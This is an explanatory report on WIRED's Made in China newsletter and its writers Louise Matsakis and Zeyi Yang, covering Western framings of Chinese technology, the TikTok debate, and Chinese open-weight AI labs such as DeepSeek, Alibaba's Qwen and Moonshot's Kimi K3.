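# Made in China, the WIRED newsletter on Chinese technology by Louise Matsakis and Zeyi Yang

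## The newsletter and its two authors

Made in China is a newsletter about Chinese technology from WIRED, the American technology magazine. Its writers are Louise Matsakis, an editor on WIRED's business desk, and Zeyi Yang, a senior writer who covers China for the same desk. It began in August 2025. Hickey (2025) published an interview with Matsakis in *Numlock Sunday* on 3 August, as the newsletter was launching. Walt Hickey, who recommended Made in China, already knew both writers' work because they had appeared in his own newsletter, Numlock News.

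This account's writer has not read the newsletter's issues and relies on interviews, public posts and outside reporting. Those sources are enough to establish who writes Made in China, what they did before, some of the stories they have reported and what their peers think of them, but not what the issues argue in detail. Any description of Matsakis's or Yang's views therefore has to come from dated statements they made elsewhere. Anything either of them said before August 2025 counts as that person's opinion at the time, not the newsletter's.

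### Louise Matsakis

Matsakis was not yet a China reporter when she first joined WIRED in December 2017, as a staff writer in New York. She had a philosophy degree from New York University and had worked as an editor at Mashable and at Motherboard, VICE Media's technology and science site. *Matsakis joins Wired as a staff writer* (Roush, 2017), published by Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, listed her interests as online communities, internet law, automated social media accounts and the largest technology companies, but not China.

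Judging by her later jobs, Matsakis seems to have come to Chinese technology through shopping apps and TikTok. She became senior editor for technology at Rest of World, a publication about technology outside the West, and worked at WIRED again in the same year. NBC News then hired her for its tech investigations team, where Talking Biz News reported she would cover Amazon and TikTok. An investigation she co-wrote on Shein, the Chinese company that sells cheap fast fashion online, won the 2022 Society of Publishers in Asia award for excellence in business reporting. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, and Semafor's *Louise Matsakis*, a staff biography, mention the prize in nearly identical words, so both probably draw on the same text by her.

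At Semafor, a news start-up, Matsakis covered artificial intelligence and China's technology industry and rose to deputy news editor. In that job she edited breaking news and helped launch a daily newsletter on Asia that had more than 100,000 subscribers, according to her World Economic Forum speaker biography. By March 2024 she was freelance and writing You May Also Like, which ChinaFile described as a newsletter about e-commerce and the worldwide rise of Chinese technology giants. Of her earlier work, this newsletter looks most like a forerunner of Made in China.

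WIRED hired her back as a senior editor that autumn. Roush (2024), in *Matsakis returns to Wired as a senior editor*, printed the staff memo in which the magazine's executive editor, Brian Barrett, announced that she would start on 11 November. Barrett praised her "innate understanding of what a WIRED story is" and said she would work closely with the magazine's US-based reporters, but he did not mention China or a newsletter. She took on Made in China about nine months into the job. She was still a senior editor in the spring of 2026, when Barrett wrote in another memo that a new colleague would "join Louise as senior editor on the business desk" (Roush, 2026, *Wired hires editors from Business Insider, Bloomberg*).

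### Zeyi Yang

Yang's route was much more direct. He graduated from Peking University and earned a master's degree in journalism and international affairs at Columbia. In June 2020 he became a reporting fellow at Rest of World, where he wrote about start-ups and entrepreneurs, and he freelanced for the South China Morning Post and Nikkei Asian Review. He also arranged and interpreted interviews with people in Wuhan for reporters at other publications. In January 2021, *Protocol hires Yang to cover China technology* (Roush, 2021) reported that Protocol, a technology news site, had hired him to cover only China.

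After Protocol, Yang joined MIT Technology Review as its reporter for China and East Asia. The magazine listed his subjects as semiconductors, electric vehicles, generative AI and social media, all of which Washington and Beijing now argue about. He also wrote its weekly newsletter, China Report, to explain the Chinese technology industry to English-language readers. According to the sign-up page, *When tech and control collide*, it was sent on Tuesday mornings.

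Yang also covers subjects that have little to do with industry. *What the West Gets Wrong about TikTok with Zeyi Yang*, a NüVoices podcast episode from April 2023, came with a biography that described his technology reporting as centred on LGBTQ rights and immigration. The biography listed awards from three journalists' associations, including one for LGBTQ journalists and one for Asian Americans, and spare-time work as a podcaster, translator and fact-checker. The pieces NüVoices recommended to listeners included his MIT Technology Review article on "Teacher Li", whose Twitter account became the main clearing house for news of protests in China.

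Talking Biz News carried the announcement that Yang was joining WIRED's business desk, based in New York. In *Zeyi Yang*, a short profile by the Shorty Awards from his time at WIRED, he is still looking for stories about LGBTQ issues and immigration as well as technology.

Before Made in China, both authors had worked at Rest of World and had run newsletters on roughly the same subject for other readers. Matsakis knew the shopping platforms and had done a lot of editing. Yang had covered hardware and had spent years writing about China on weekly deadlines.

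### Two stories from November 2025

Matsakis posted publicly about the pair's work in November 2025, and two of the pieces she mentioned show how wide the beat is.

One was an issue by Yang on TikTok's shopping business. TikTok Shop, the store inside the video app where people buy things they have just watched someone demonstrate, had opened in the United States only two years before. Gutelle (2025) reported in *With $19 billion in quarterly sales, TikTok Shop now rivals eBay* that the analytics firm EchoTik estimated shoppers worldwide spent $19 billion there between July and September 2025, compared with $33.2 billion in all of 2024. American shoppers accounted for $4 billion to $4.5 billion of the quarter's total, more than those of any other country.

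eBay reported $20.1 billion for the same three months, up 10% on the year. Both figures are gross merchandise value, the total buyers paid for goods on the platform, and most of that money goes to the sellers. eBay's own revenue for the quarter was $2.8 billion, or about 14 cents for each dollar of goods sold. The eBay figure comes from the company's accounts, but the TikTok figure is an outsider's estimate. EMARKETER's *TikTok Shop's $19 billion Q3 puts it within striking distance of eBay* repeats that estimate, so it isn't independent support. The two articles also disagree about American growth. Gutelle writes that US sales more than doubled in a year, while EMARKETER reports a 125% rise in a single quarter. Since a 125% rise is also "more than doubling", one of the two has probably mislabelled the period. These caveats don't change the main point, that a Chinese-owned shop had come close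 to eBay's size very quickly.

TikTok faced the threat of a federal ban throughout 2025. The e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas told WIRED, in a remark that Gutelle quotes, that attention to the ban had made people almost forget TikTok Shop's slow, steady gain in American online retail. Yang wrote the story, though readers might have expected it from Matsakis, who wrote You May Also Like.

The other piece was a joint report on the removal of two of China's biggest gay dating apps, Blued and Finka, from Apple's Chinese App Store over a weekend that month. Gay City News' *Apple removes gay dating apps from Chinese app store* credited WIRED with the news and with Apple's explanation that the company had acted on an order from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The apps reportedly still worked for people who already had them, but were no longer available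 to download.

The Associated Press then confirmed the removal. In its report, which Newsday carried, an Apple spokesperson gave the same explanation. The agency checked the store on the Tuesday and found both apps missing, although an "express" version of Blued was still there. It also reported that one company, BlueCity, owns both apps, and that Grindr disappeared from the same store in 2022. China decriminalised homosexuality in 1997, but the authorities have lately forced some LGBTQ groups to stop work. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the agency that Apple was probably the foreign technology company in China most willing to comply with the country's internet rules, because it cannot afford to lose the market.

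In the first story, a Chinese-owned company is winning American customers, and in the second, an American company removed the apps. Neither is about AI or has much to do with which country is ahead. The newsletter's coverage of Chinese technology evidently includes what foreign companies do in China and what Chinese companies do abroad, and Yang's long-standing interest in LGBTQ rights matters as much to it as his knowledge of chips.

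### What China specialists make of it

The clearest endorsement came on the Sinica Podcast, Kaiser Kuo's weekly discussion of current affairs in China, which ends with guests recommending things to read. *Transcript* (Kuo, 2026), the write-up of an 18 February episode with Kyle Chan, lists Chan's two recommendations, Made in China and The Wire China. Chan is a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and studies industrial policy and technology flows between the United States and China. Specialists regard him highly, and so many Sinica guests had named him in the segment on other people's work that Kuo declared him ineligible for further mentions. The show notes don't include his reasons for recommending the newsletter.

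A week later, the writer Yi-Ling Liu chose Yang for that segment, according to the *Transcript* of 25 February 2026. The podcast's notes call Made in China "excellent", though the word may not be Liu's. She had just published *The Wall Dancers*, a book about the Chinese internet that follows five people, including Ma Baoli, the former policeman who founded Blued. China Books Review's *Yi-Ling Liu* records that she was China editor at Rest of World and has also written for WIRED.

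Hickey, for his part, predicted "a fascinating look at China", but he was writing before there was much to look at.

These recommendations are good evidence that people who study Chinese technology for a living think the newsletter is worth their time, but they don't show whether a given issue is accurate. The Apple story is better evidence of accuracy, at least for the reporting, because another newsroom asked the company and got the same answer.

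### Some terms of the trade

Arguments about Chinese AI turn on a handful of terms.

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers so that others can download, run and modify the model. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and users can reach it only through the developer's app or paid interface. Many people say "open-source" when they mean open-weight, as in *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026), a selection of Chinese technology news from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University. (Qwen is the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.) Open-weight and open-source are not quite the same, since a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data and code private.

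Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer asks the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains the new model to produce similar ones. The developer does not need the stronger model's weights, so it can distil a closed model by using it, with or without the owner's approval.

Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad, in this case advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. They matter to AI because developers need large numbers of these chips to train and run their models. The subject was still current in the summer of 2026, when ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) covered both direct purchases of export-controlled processors and a new model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

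Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, protection, procurement or regulation. ETO's selection for early 2026 includes a current Chinese example, a national policy for bringing AI into manufacturing. The policy emphasizes "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

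## How Chinese technology companies are portrayed in the West

Louise Matsakis thinks Western coverage of China has two stock stories, one in which the country is about to collapse and another in which it is about to take over the world. She made the case at greatest length in *What the US-China Divide Means for Tech*, an interview with Paris Marx on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, released on 12 January 2023. She was then a reporter at Semafor, and this was two and a half years before Made in China began, so the argument is her own.

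### Schrödinger's China

Matsakis calls the habit Schrödinger's China, a name she took from analysts she didn't identify. It refers to the thought experiment in which a cat in a closed box counts as both alive and dead until someone looks.

In Semafor's *On YouTube, China is always about to collapse* (2023), Louise Matsakis described a genre of videos that kept predicting the end of the Chinese economy. In September 2022 a channel called Casgains Academy said the economy had 34 days left, and the video drew 3.2 million views. Graham Stephan, an estate agent and investor with more than four million subscribers, said the collapse was coming, and a few weeks later said it had got worse. One of his viewers complained of hearing this at least 278 times in 20 years. Many of the presenters didn't appear to speak or read Mandarin. Some channels had ties to Falun Gong, a religious movement that Beijing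 persecutes, but Matsakis thought the rest were mostly made to get views.

She thought the videos exaggerated something she also saw in newspapers. When people across China protested against COVID-19 lockdowns in November 2022, some mainstream commentators immediately asked whether the Communist Party would fall. She said protests in the United States rarely lead commentators to ask whether the government will fall. She may well be right, but she didn't count or name any articles, so her evidence about the press is much weaker than her evidence about YouTube.

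The two stories can also both be partly true. A country can have a troubled housing market and a very good electric-car industry at the same time. Matsakis told Marx that the right answer to almost any question about China is yes and no. She acknowledged in her own article that growth had slowed and that the government had cracked down on technology companies. She objects to people treating one part of the picture as the whole.

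She blames part of the problem on a shortage of reporting, which left speculation and fear to fill the gap. China had kept its borders closed for three years, and by her estimate only a few dozen journalists were still publishing in English from inside the country, with little freedom to move around.

The shortage of foreign correspondents in China has outlasted the pandemic. Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for Rest of World, told the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025 that foreign outlets still struggle to get journalists' visas and that Chinese citizens usually can't work as foreign correspondents at home. She does most of her reporting by phone and by following people online. Tianyu Fang told the newsletter jasmi.news that the problem partly dates to 2020, when Washington expelled Chinese reporters and Beijing expelled American ones in retaliation. Lingling Wei, who had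 to leave that year, is now The Wall Street Journal's chief China correspondent, according to the Hoover Institution.

Zhou said Chinese entrepreneurs avoid English-language media because they expect reporters to turn whatever they say into a story about the United States and China, a further difficulty that Matsakis didn't mention. Coverage that treats every company as part of a conflict between the two countries therefore gives companies a reason to keep quiet, which leaves later reporters with less information. Yang, in New York, and Matsakis, who was living in Los Angeles in 2023, face much the same problem.

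More contentiously, Matsakis said that American politicians often invoke a simplified China to win support for something they already wanted, such as a chip factory or an immigration rule. She said technology companies do the same when they warn that regulation would let China get ahead in AI. She thinks some of the resulting policies might be good, but she would rather hear people argue for medical research because Americans get cancer than because the US is competing with China.

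Matsakis thinks Americans have forgotten that they talked about Japan in the same way in the 1980s. She remembered an Atlantic cover with the headline "Containing Japan" and a sumo wrestler as big as the Earth, which she called incredibly racist. Marx added that Washington had supported American chipmakers against Japanese competition and made agreements with Japan on chip prices. The comparison is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls China the first rival of its kind, but it doesn't show whether the present fears are justified. Japan, unlike China, was also a democracy and an American ally.

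### TikTok, Shein and Temu

Matsakis's argument is easiest to check against the treatment of TikTok. She said that by January 2023 as many as 19 American states had banned the app from government devices, and that Congress had done the same. Temu, a Chinese shopping app, had spent weeks at or near the top of the American download charts, and Shein had millions of teenage customers. Both apps could collect data from American phones, yet she saw no comparable concern about either, which suggests that worry about Chinese companies holding Americans' data doesn't fully explain the focus on TikTok.

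She also doubted that the bans would protect anyone. The US government had already blamed China for hacking the federal personnel office, a far more valuable target than a junior congressman's phone. American companies were collecting and trading personal data with few restrictions, and Congress had held hundreds of hearings on the technology industry without passing a national privacy law. She said officials in Georgia had loosened their ban once they realised that college football teams used TikTok for recruiting.

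Matsakis's comparison of TikTok with Temu supports her argument less than she wanted it to. A government that wanted to sway opinion would get much more out of TikTok, which chooses the videos its users see (150 million Americans, by the figure she gave that March), than out of Temu, which sells goods. A critic can also accept that the policy is inconsistent and conclude that Washington should restrict more apps. Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok* argues roughly this and suggests that Chinese games and shopping platforms could also be used to manipulate opinion. Matsakis prefers a privacy law that covers every company, partly because she thinks app bans copy an authoritarian government's methods and encourage other countries to do the same.

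Later events gave some support to her argument that banning apps one at a time is futile. When TikTok faced a US shutdown in January 2025, its users moved to RedNote, another Chinese app. RedNote gained 700,000 users in two days and became the most downloaded app in the country, according to Project Syndicate's *The TikTok Boomerang*. The article judged the safeguards on platforms like RedNote to be even weaker than TikTok's.

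In March 2024, just after the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to sell the app's American business or lose access to the market, ChinaFile (2024) asked a group of specialists for their views. This time Matsakis gave lawmakers more credit. She wrote that many of them wanted to keep China from controlling important internet infrastructure, as they had when they shut the telecoms company Huawei out of 5G networks. For some, worry about children might matter even more. At both hearings where TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, had testified, members asked him more about minors than about ByteDance.

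Her impression was slightly different the morning after the first hearing, when she said on WNYC, the New York public radio station, that she had heard "just as many" questions about child safety as about Chinese ownership. Both accounts fit her view that "China" often stands in for some other concern, since a law to protect children would also have to cover Instagram and YouTube.

She ended her ChinaFile piece by suggesting that China had "arguably already won", because the panic in Washington had made the party's way of governing the internet look legitimate, and other governments could now cite it when they blocked American platforms. Her wording is odd, since a year earlier she had been asking people what winning against China would even mean.

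Yang discussed the same fears on the NüVoices podcast on 12 April 2023, less than three weeks after Chew's first hearing. The hosts asked which concerns about TikTok and ByteDance were valid, where Congress and the Western media had oversimplified, and whether the app really was "digital fentanyl". The show notes list these questions without his answers, and no written statement of his position turned up elsewhere, so he may not share Matsakis's view.

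A popular claim at the time was that Douyin, ByteDance's version of TikTok for China, shows children wholesome videos while TikTok shows American children rubbish. Matsakis told WNYC that Douyin was more sanitised, but only because ByteDance would face repercussions if it didn't censor heavily. In the ChinaFile exchange, Rui Zhong doubted that Douyin was so clean. Chinese users go there for low-brow comedy, fashion and food, and censors still delete a lot of content. They censored an influencer's tank-shaped cake just before the 4 June anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings.

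### What the companies want

Matsakis advises Western readers to think of Chinese technology companies first as businesses that want to grow quickly and make money. Many of them had investors like Silicon Valley's, organised themselves like its start-ups and sold to the same kind of customer, well-off people in big cities, so they caused similar problems. She said an underpaid courier delivering bubble tea in Shanghai isn't very different from one delivering a burger in San Francisco. After a viral Chinese investigation showed couriers riding the wrong way down one-way streets to meet their deadlines, the Chinese government stepped in to protect them, while American states were still fighting over how to treat Uber drivers.

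She added that ByteDance's founder was not a party member and had once written a blog post against China's ban on Google and Facebook. American employees at TikTok complained to her about meetings in Mandarin. She sympathised, but supposed that Google's staff around the world felt the same about meetings in English.

She said of the resemblance that "almost all of the data bears that out," but she didn't cite any data. Zhou's interviews are better evidence. The people she talks to want to build a reputation and survive fierce competition at home, and many entrepreneurs want to get out of the "tech war" because it loses them American customers. Zhou calls it a stereotype that every Chinese business exists to compete with America, though she acknowledges some nationalism and doesn't think politics is irrelevant. Her view isn't completely independent, since Matsakis used to be an editor at Rest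 of World.

Matsakis is comparing what the companies want, and she accepts that they aren't equally free to pursue it. She says Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, "basically disappeared for two years" after he criticised the government, and that he could never talk about Chinese officials the way Elon Musk talks about American politicians. She put it more strongly on WNYC, saying Xi Jinping had made it very clear that he and the party ultimately control what companies like ByteDance do.

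The history of the gay dating app Blued, whose removal from Apple's Chinese store Matsakis and Yang reported, mostly resembles that of a Californian start-up. Yi-Ling Liu told its story to KQED, the San Francisco broadcaster, in February 2026. Its founder, Ma Baoli, copied the idea from an American app, Jack'd, and in Liu's account set out to "build community without activism". The company listed in New York in 2020, failed to turn a profit and left the exchange two years later. The exception is that Ma, who had already won over officials by running HIV testing with the health authorities, showed investors a photograph of himself shaking hands with the senior leader Li Keqiang.

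### What the state can make them do

TikTok's critics say ByteDance's motives don't matter if it has to obey orders anyway. The Jamestown Foundation argues that the company has no practical way, legal or otherwise, to resist party pressure. In the ChinaFile exchange, Kokas (2024) wrote that TikTok was the only major social media app in America whose algorithm needed Chinese approval for export and whose parent company was subject to Chinese national security data audits.

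A company that wants to make money has a reason to comply with a government order if refusing would mean losing its business in China. Apple, which is not seen as an arm of the Communist Party, took down Blued when China's internet regulator told it to.

Matsakis acknowledges the control but disputes the remedy. She told WNYC that Beijing doesn't need TikTok to get Americans' data, because data brokers sell it and hackers steal it. Kaiser Kuo made the same point to ChinaFile and added that legislators had rejected Project Texas, a plan to keep American users' data on servers run by the US company Oracle under American oversight. Kokas takes the threat from TikTok much more seriously than they do, but she too regretted that Washington wouldn't pass strong data protection rules for all companies.

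A privacy law wouldn't satisfy Julian Ku, another contributor. He pointed out that American law has restricted foreign ownership of broadcasters since the Radio Act of 1912, and that the House bill applied the existing 20% cap to apps from hostile countries. By his argument, Congress doesn't need to show that TikTok did anything wrong, just as it wouldn't need to show wrongdoing to stop a foreign company from buying CBS. Matsakis doesn't appear to have answered this. Graham Webster did in part, objecting that ownership is a poor guide to control because a company with investors in a rival country can still run itself, and a wholly American company can be compromised.

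In January 2026, ByteDance finalised the sale of TikTok's American operations to a group of American investors that included allies of Donald Trump. KQED reported that users then complained about the app's new data collection policy and said that videos about immigration raids and criticism of Trump seemed to have vanished from their feeds. These complaints don't prove that the new owners censored anything, but they show that some users still distrusted the app after the sale.

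In response to concerns about Chinese censorship, Matsakis says TikTok carries plenty of material Xi would dislike. She told WNYC that when people call it a vessel for party messaging, she assumes they have never downloaded it. She also agreed that one Chinese dissident who used it to criticise Beijing was typical of a lot of what she saw there. Such posts show that TikTok doesn't block all criticism of China, but it could still show certain subjects to fewer people. Jordan Schneider said on ChinaTalk in March 2024 that TikTok searches for the Houston Rockets, the basketball team whose general manager had backed Hong Kong's protesters, once returned no results. Matsakis doesn't seem to have addressed that example.

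Little harm from TikTok had been documented by the time the ban was due to take effect. Stanley (2025), in a policy note for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, found that the national security case rested more on potential harm than on actual harm. The House committee's 18-page report established that TikTok collected a great deal of data and that its parent company fell under Chinese jurisdiction, which created the potential for abuse.

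In one well-known case of abuse, however, ByteDance staff looked at the TikTok data of several journalists to find out which employees were leaking to them. Matsakis explained on WNYC that this was an internal hunt for leakers and called it a "really unfortunate scandal", but admitted that it was just the kind of thing lawmakers feared. Emily Baker-White, whose book on TikTok is reviewed in *Information Looking for People* (Barrett, 2026), had already published articles in 2022 that cast doubt on the company's claim that it was keeping American users' data away from ByteDance and the Chinese government. The staff misused the data for the sort of reason any large company might, which fits Matsakis's picture of their motives. But their access also means that an official with a hold over ByteDance would have had useful data to ask for.

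### Chinamaxxing

By early 2026 some young Americans had begun to admire China. NPR's *Some Gen Z Americans can't stop 'Chinamaxxing'* (2026) described the trend, whose name comes from "maxxing", internet slang for going all in. People drank hot water instead of iced lattes, wore slippers indoors and said they were at "a very Chinese time" in their lives. Influencers of Chinese descent such as Sherry Zhu helped spread the joke. The streamer Hasan Piker, who had broadcast from China the year before, told NPR that while life in America kept getting worse, he would open TikTok and see trains everywhere in Chongqing.

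Yang discussed the trend on KJZZ, an Arizona public radio station, on 30 January, while Made in China was running. According to the presenter's summary in *Are you in a Chinese time of your life like many people on TikTok* (2026), he thought it revealed a lot more about the state of America than about China. Liu told NPR much the same. Kuo had made the same point two years earlier about the TikTok bill, which he attributed to moral panic. People who know China well have thus interpreted both American fear of China and American admiration for it as reflecting America more than China.

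Matsakis complained in 2023 that Westerners treat China as a mythical place against which to judge their own society. A video admiring a train in Chongqing can serve that purpose as well as one predicting China's collapse. In *Is China's soft power really rising, or is America's just crumbling?*, published on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith called the enthusiasm for China "fascination and respect from a great distance". He noted that most of the fans weren't watching Chinese dramas or playing Chinese games, and that their favourite Chinese-style jacket was made by the German company Adidas. He also quoted an article by Daniel Cheng in the socialist magazine Jacobin on what the videos leave out, including that the poorest fifth of Chinese families spend 57% of their household earnings on their children's education.

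Some of the sharpest criticism came from the diaspora. Cherie Wong, a Hong Kong Canadian activist, said a very Chinese time in her family was when her grandparents saw their schoolteachers executed for being intellectuals. The Week's *Chinamaxxing* quoted the food writer Jenny Lau, who called the trend "Orientalism by any other name".

It also revived the takeover story. In a Taipei Times column, Coco Khan cited a New York Post piece that accused the influencers of "defecting to another superpower". She thought this was a bit strong, since they had only become interested in things like fruit tea.

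Admiration has so far done less damage than fear, since it hasn't led to any laws, and it may do some good. University of Maryland's *Progressives Should Show Real Solidarity With China* called Americans' interest in ordinary Chinese life refreshing, because such things get little attention in Washington's security debates or Beijing's grand ceremonies. Shaoyu Yuan, who studies Chinese soft power, told NPR that memes about daily habits can make people less defensive. He also suspected that TikTok's feed was making China look good and America look bad, though he could only guess because the algorithm isn't public.

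Still, boiling apples teaches people little about ByteDance or Alibaba. Matsakis said in 2023 that she wanted more Americans to study in China and learn Mandarin. According to Smith, tourism to China in 2024 was still far below its pre-pandemic level, and the number of Americans studying there had fallen even further.

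## Chinese AI labs and open-weight models

On the podcast Tech Won't Save Us in January 2023, Louise Matsakis said that when people told her America had to beat China in technology, she liked to ask them what winning would mean, and they were often dumbfounded. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two months earlier, and American companies were already using China as an argument against regulation. Some said they had to bring their most advanced AI tools to market immediately, despite the risks, or China would do it first. People who adopt this race framing judge a technology policy by whether it helps the United States beat China.

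### What would winning be?

Matsakis couldn't identify the point at which America would have won the AI race with China. She asked whether it would be when China's economy collapsed or when its government fell, and whether Americans would then turn off ChatGPT and abandon their research projects. If nobody can say when the race ends, companies can keep using it to justify whatever they want. She imagined Google, Facebook and Amazon ending up more powerful than ever, and herself giving Google her diary so that America wouldn't lose.

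Matsakis also thought the companies had become more critical of China for business reasons. Mark Zuckerberg had courted Beijing while Facebook hoped to enter the Chinese market, and once that hope was gone, he and others had much less to lose by criticising China. She didn't deny that China's growing power was a worry, but she wanted politicians to give a policy a specific purpose, such as punishing a particular human rights abuse, because "to compete" leaves the goal unstated.

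The best reply is that a lead can matter even if the race never ends. A country with much better AI might be able to break into its rival's computer networks or design better weapons. If AI also speeds up research into the next generation of AI, a lead of a few months could grow until the other side can't catch up. Winning would then mean avoiding the weaker position, and wouldn't require a collapse in Beijing. The argument also has an economic version. Ngor Luong, a policy analyst interviewed in CSIS's *China's Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Open AI Strategy*, has written a paper arguing that China's open approach to AI reinforces its industrial dominance.

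I think this is a good answer to Matsakis's question, but a poor argument for leaving AI companies alone. A company that wants to escape a safety rule still has to show that the rule would make America lose its lead and that China wouldn't slow down as well. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin called the claim that America must run as fast as possible because China won't slow down "complete BS". Jordan Schneider argued on ChinaTalk that the most durable advantage comes from computing power rather than the quality of models. If he is right, releasing a model a few months early brings little lasting advantage.

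### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, released the open-weight model R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. The chipmaker Nvidia then suffered the biggest one-day loss of any company in American stock market history, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a 2025 Stanford study of Chinese open-weight models by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues.

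Several broadcasters interviewed Zeyi Yang about DeepSeek. He spoke to ABC News on 28 January 2025 for *What DeepSeek means for the future of AI and its rivals*, and was the guest on Slate's *The DeepSeek Panic*. He also appeared on KCRW, a Californian public radio station, in *The Chinese AI startup disrupting the tech industry*. KCRW's summary describes DeepSeek's chatbot as an open-source rival to ChatGPT that the company claims is more efficient, and says DeepSeek's rise improves China's position in the AI race. The summary doesn't quote Yang, so the race framing may be the station's rather than his. All three appearances seem to date from before Made in China, and no later interview in which either author discusses Chinese AI labs at length has turned up.

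The American reaction to DeepSeek fits Matsakis's complaint. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Donald Trump called it a wake-up call. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that much of the press also framed the story in terms of geopolitics. Meinhardt and colleagues record that Trump's White House AI adviser, David Sacks, cited R1 as a reason for the federal government to regulate AI less, an argument Matsakis had described two years earlier.

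The US government doesn't always put the AI race with China ahead of safety, however. In June 2026 it had two of the American company Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, withdrawn, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). It did so for safety reasons, even though China was catching up. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told ChinaTalk that as late as March, officials would have thought anyone who predicted such a thing was nuts.

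### Why the labs publish their weights

Chinese labs give their models away largely for business reasons, hoping that users will pay for something else. Alibaba, China's leading cloud provider, wants companies that adopt its Qwen models to rent its computers. Meinhardt and colleagues give the example of Singapore's national AI programme, which chose Qwen as the basis for its main language model, a choice that may bring Alibaba more customers in the region.

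DeepSeek has no large cloud business, so it has reportedly installed models on the computers of Chinese public bodies that worry about security. By March 2025 at least 72 local government agencies had built DeepSeek's models into their systems. It isn't yet clear how much money either approach will make.

Publishing weights also earns researchers credibility abroad, and once some labs do it, others find it hard to keep their models closed. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models until June 2025, when the company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Licences have also become less restrictive. Alibaba limited some of its 2024 models to research use, but its Qwen3 licence allows almost any use.

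A shortage of computing power makes the strategy more attractive, because American chip restrictions limit how many users a Chinese lab can serve from its own machines. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that a lab can get around this by letting other companies run its model on their hardware. The lab can still sell subscriptions, and its influence spreads further than its own data centres would allow. Chan didn't think the chip restrictions fully explained the preference for open weights.

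The Chinese government also favours open release and has promoted open-source technology in its AI plans since 2017. Abroad, it contrasts Chinese openness with American export controls and closed models. But Meinhardt and colleagues found that the state had mostly encouraged open models indirectly rather than subsidising their developers. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous, and Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after that.

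This supports Matsakis's advice to think of Chinese technology companies first as businesses. The advice applies less well to Z.ai, another leading lab, which has state investors. The government also paid for much of the education and research that produced the labs' engineers, and it has reportedly restricted the travel of some DeepSeek executives.

The Chinese government's support for open-source AI may not last. Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. But on Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), Kaiser Kuo pointed out that only one line of the speech said China should encourage open source, and that this line restated existing policy.

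### How many people use them

Most of the evidence on adoption comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads there in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. That September, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded model family, and 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese models. By early 2026 Qwen had passed 700 million downloads, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand*.

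Downloads are a rough guide to use, because a programmer can download a model ten times and abandon it, while a company can serve millions of people from one copy. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay to use hundreds of competing models, measures how much text the models process. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places in its rankings, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. But OpenRouter's users probably care more about price than most customers do, and its figures exclude companies that run models on their own machines.

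### Kimi K3

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and said it was the largest open-weight model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters. On Moonshot's own tests, it generally did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but worse than Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, Scientific American reported. Chan thinks open weights help to solve this problem. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a discussion from Tsinghua University's CISS in Beijing, confirms that K3 became the largest open-weight model to date.

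Much of the appeal of Chinese models is their price. In the episode *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) discussed K3 and the competition with American companies. According to Brookings' summary of the episode, Chinese models have 90% of the capabilities of an American model for less money. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less and are good enough for many routine tasks.

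Those are general comparisons, and K3 itself is expensive to run. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people would need a company to run the model for them, but because the weights are open, they can choose which one.

Moonshot followed it in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by training K3 further. It came fourth on the Intelligence Index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, with 55 points, 11 more than its predecessor, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's own run of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computing tasks, it scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis said it would be the highest-ranked open-weight model on its index once the weights were released.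 They were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion in late 2025 to about $50 billion after a funding round that Bloomberg reported in October 2026.

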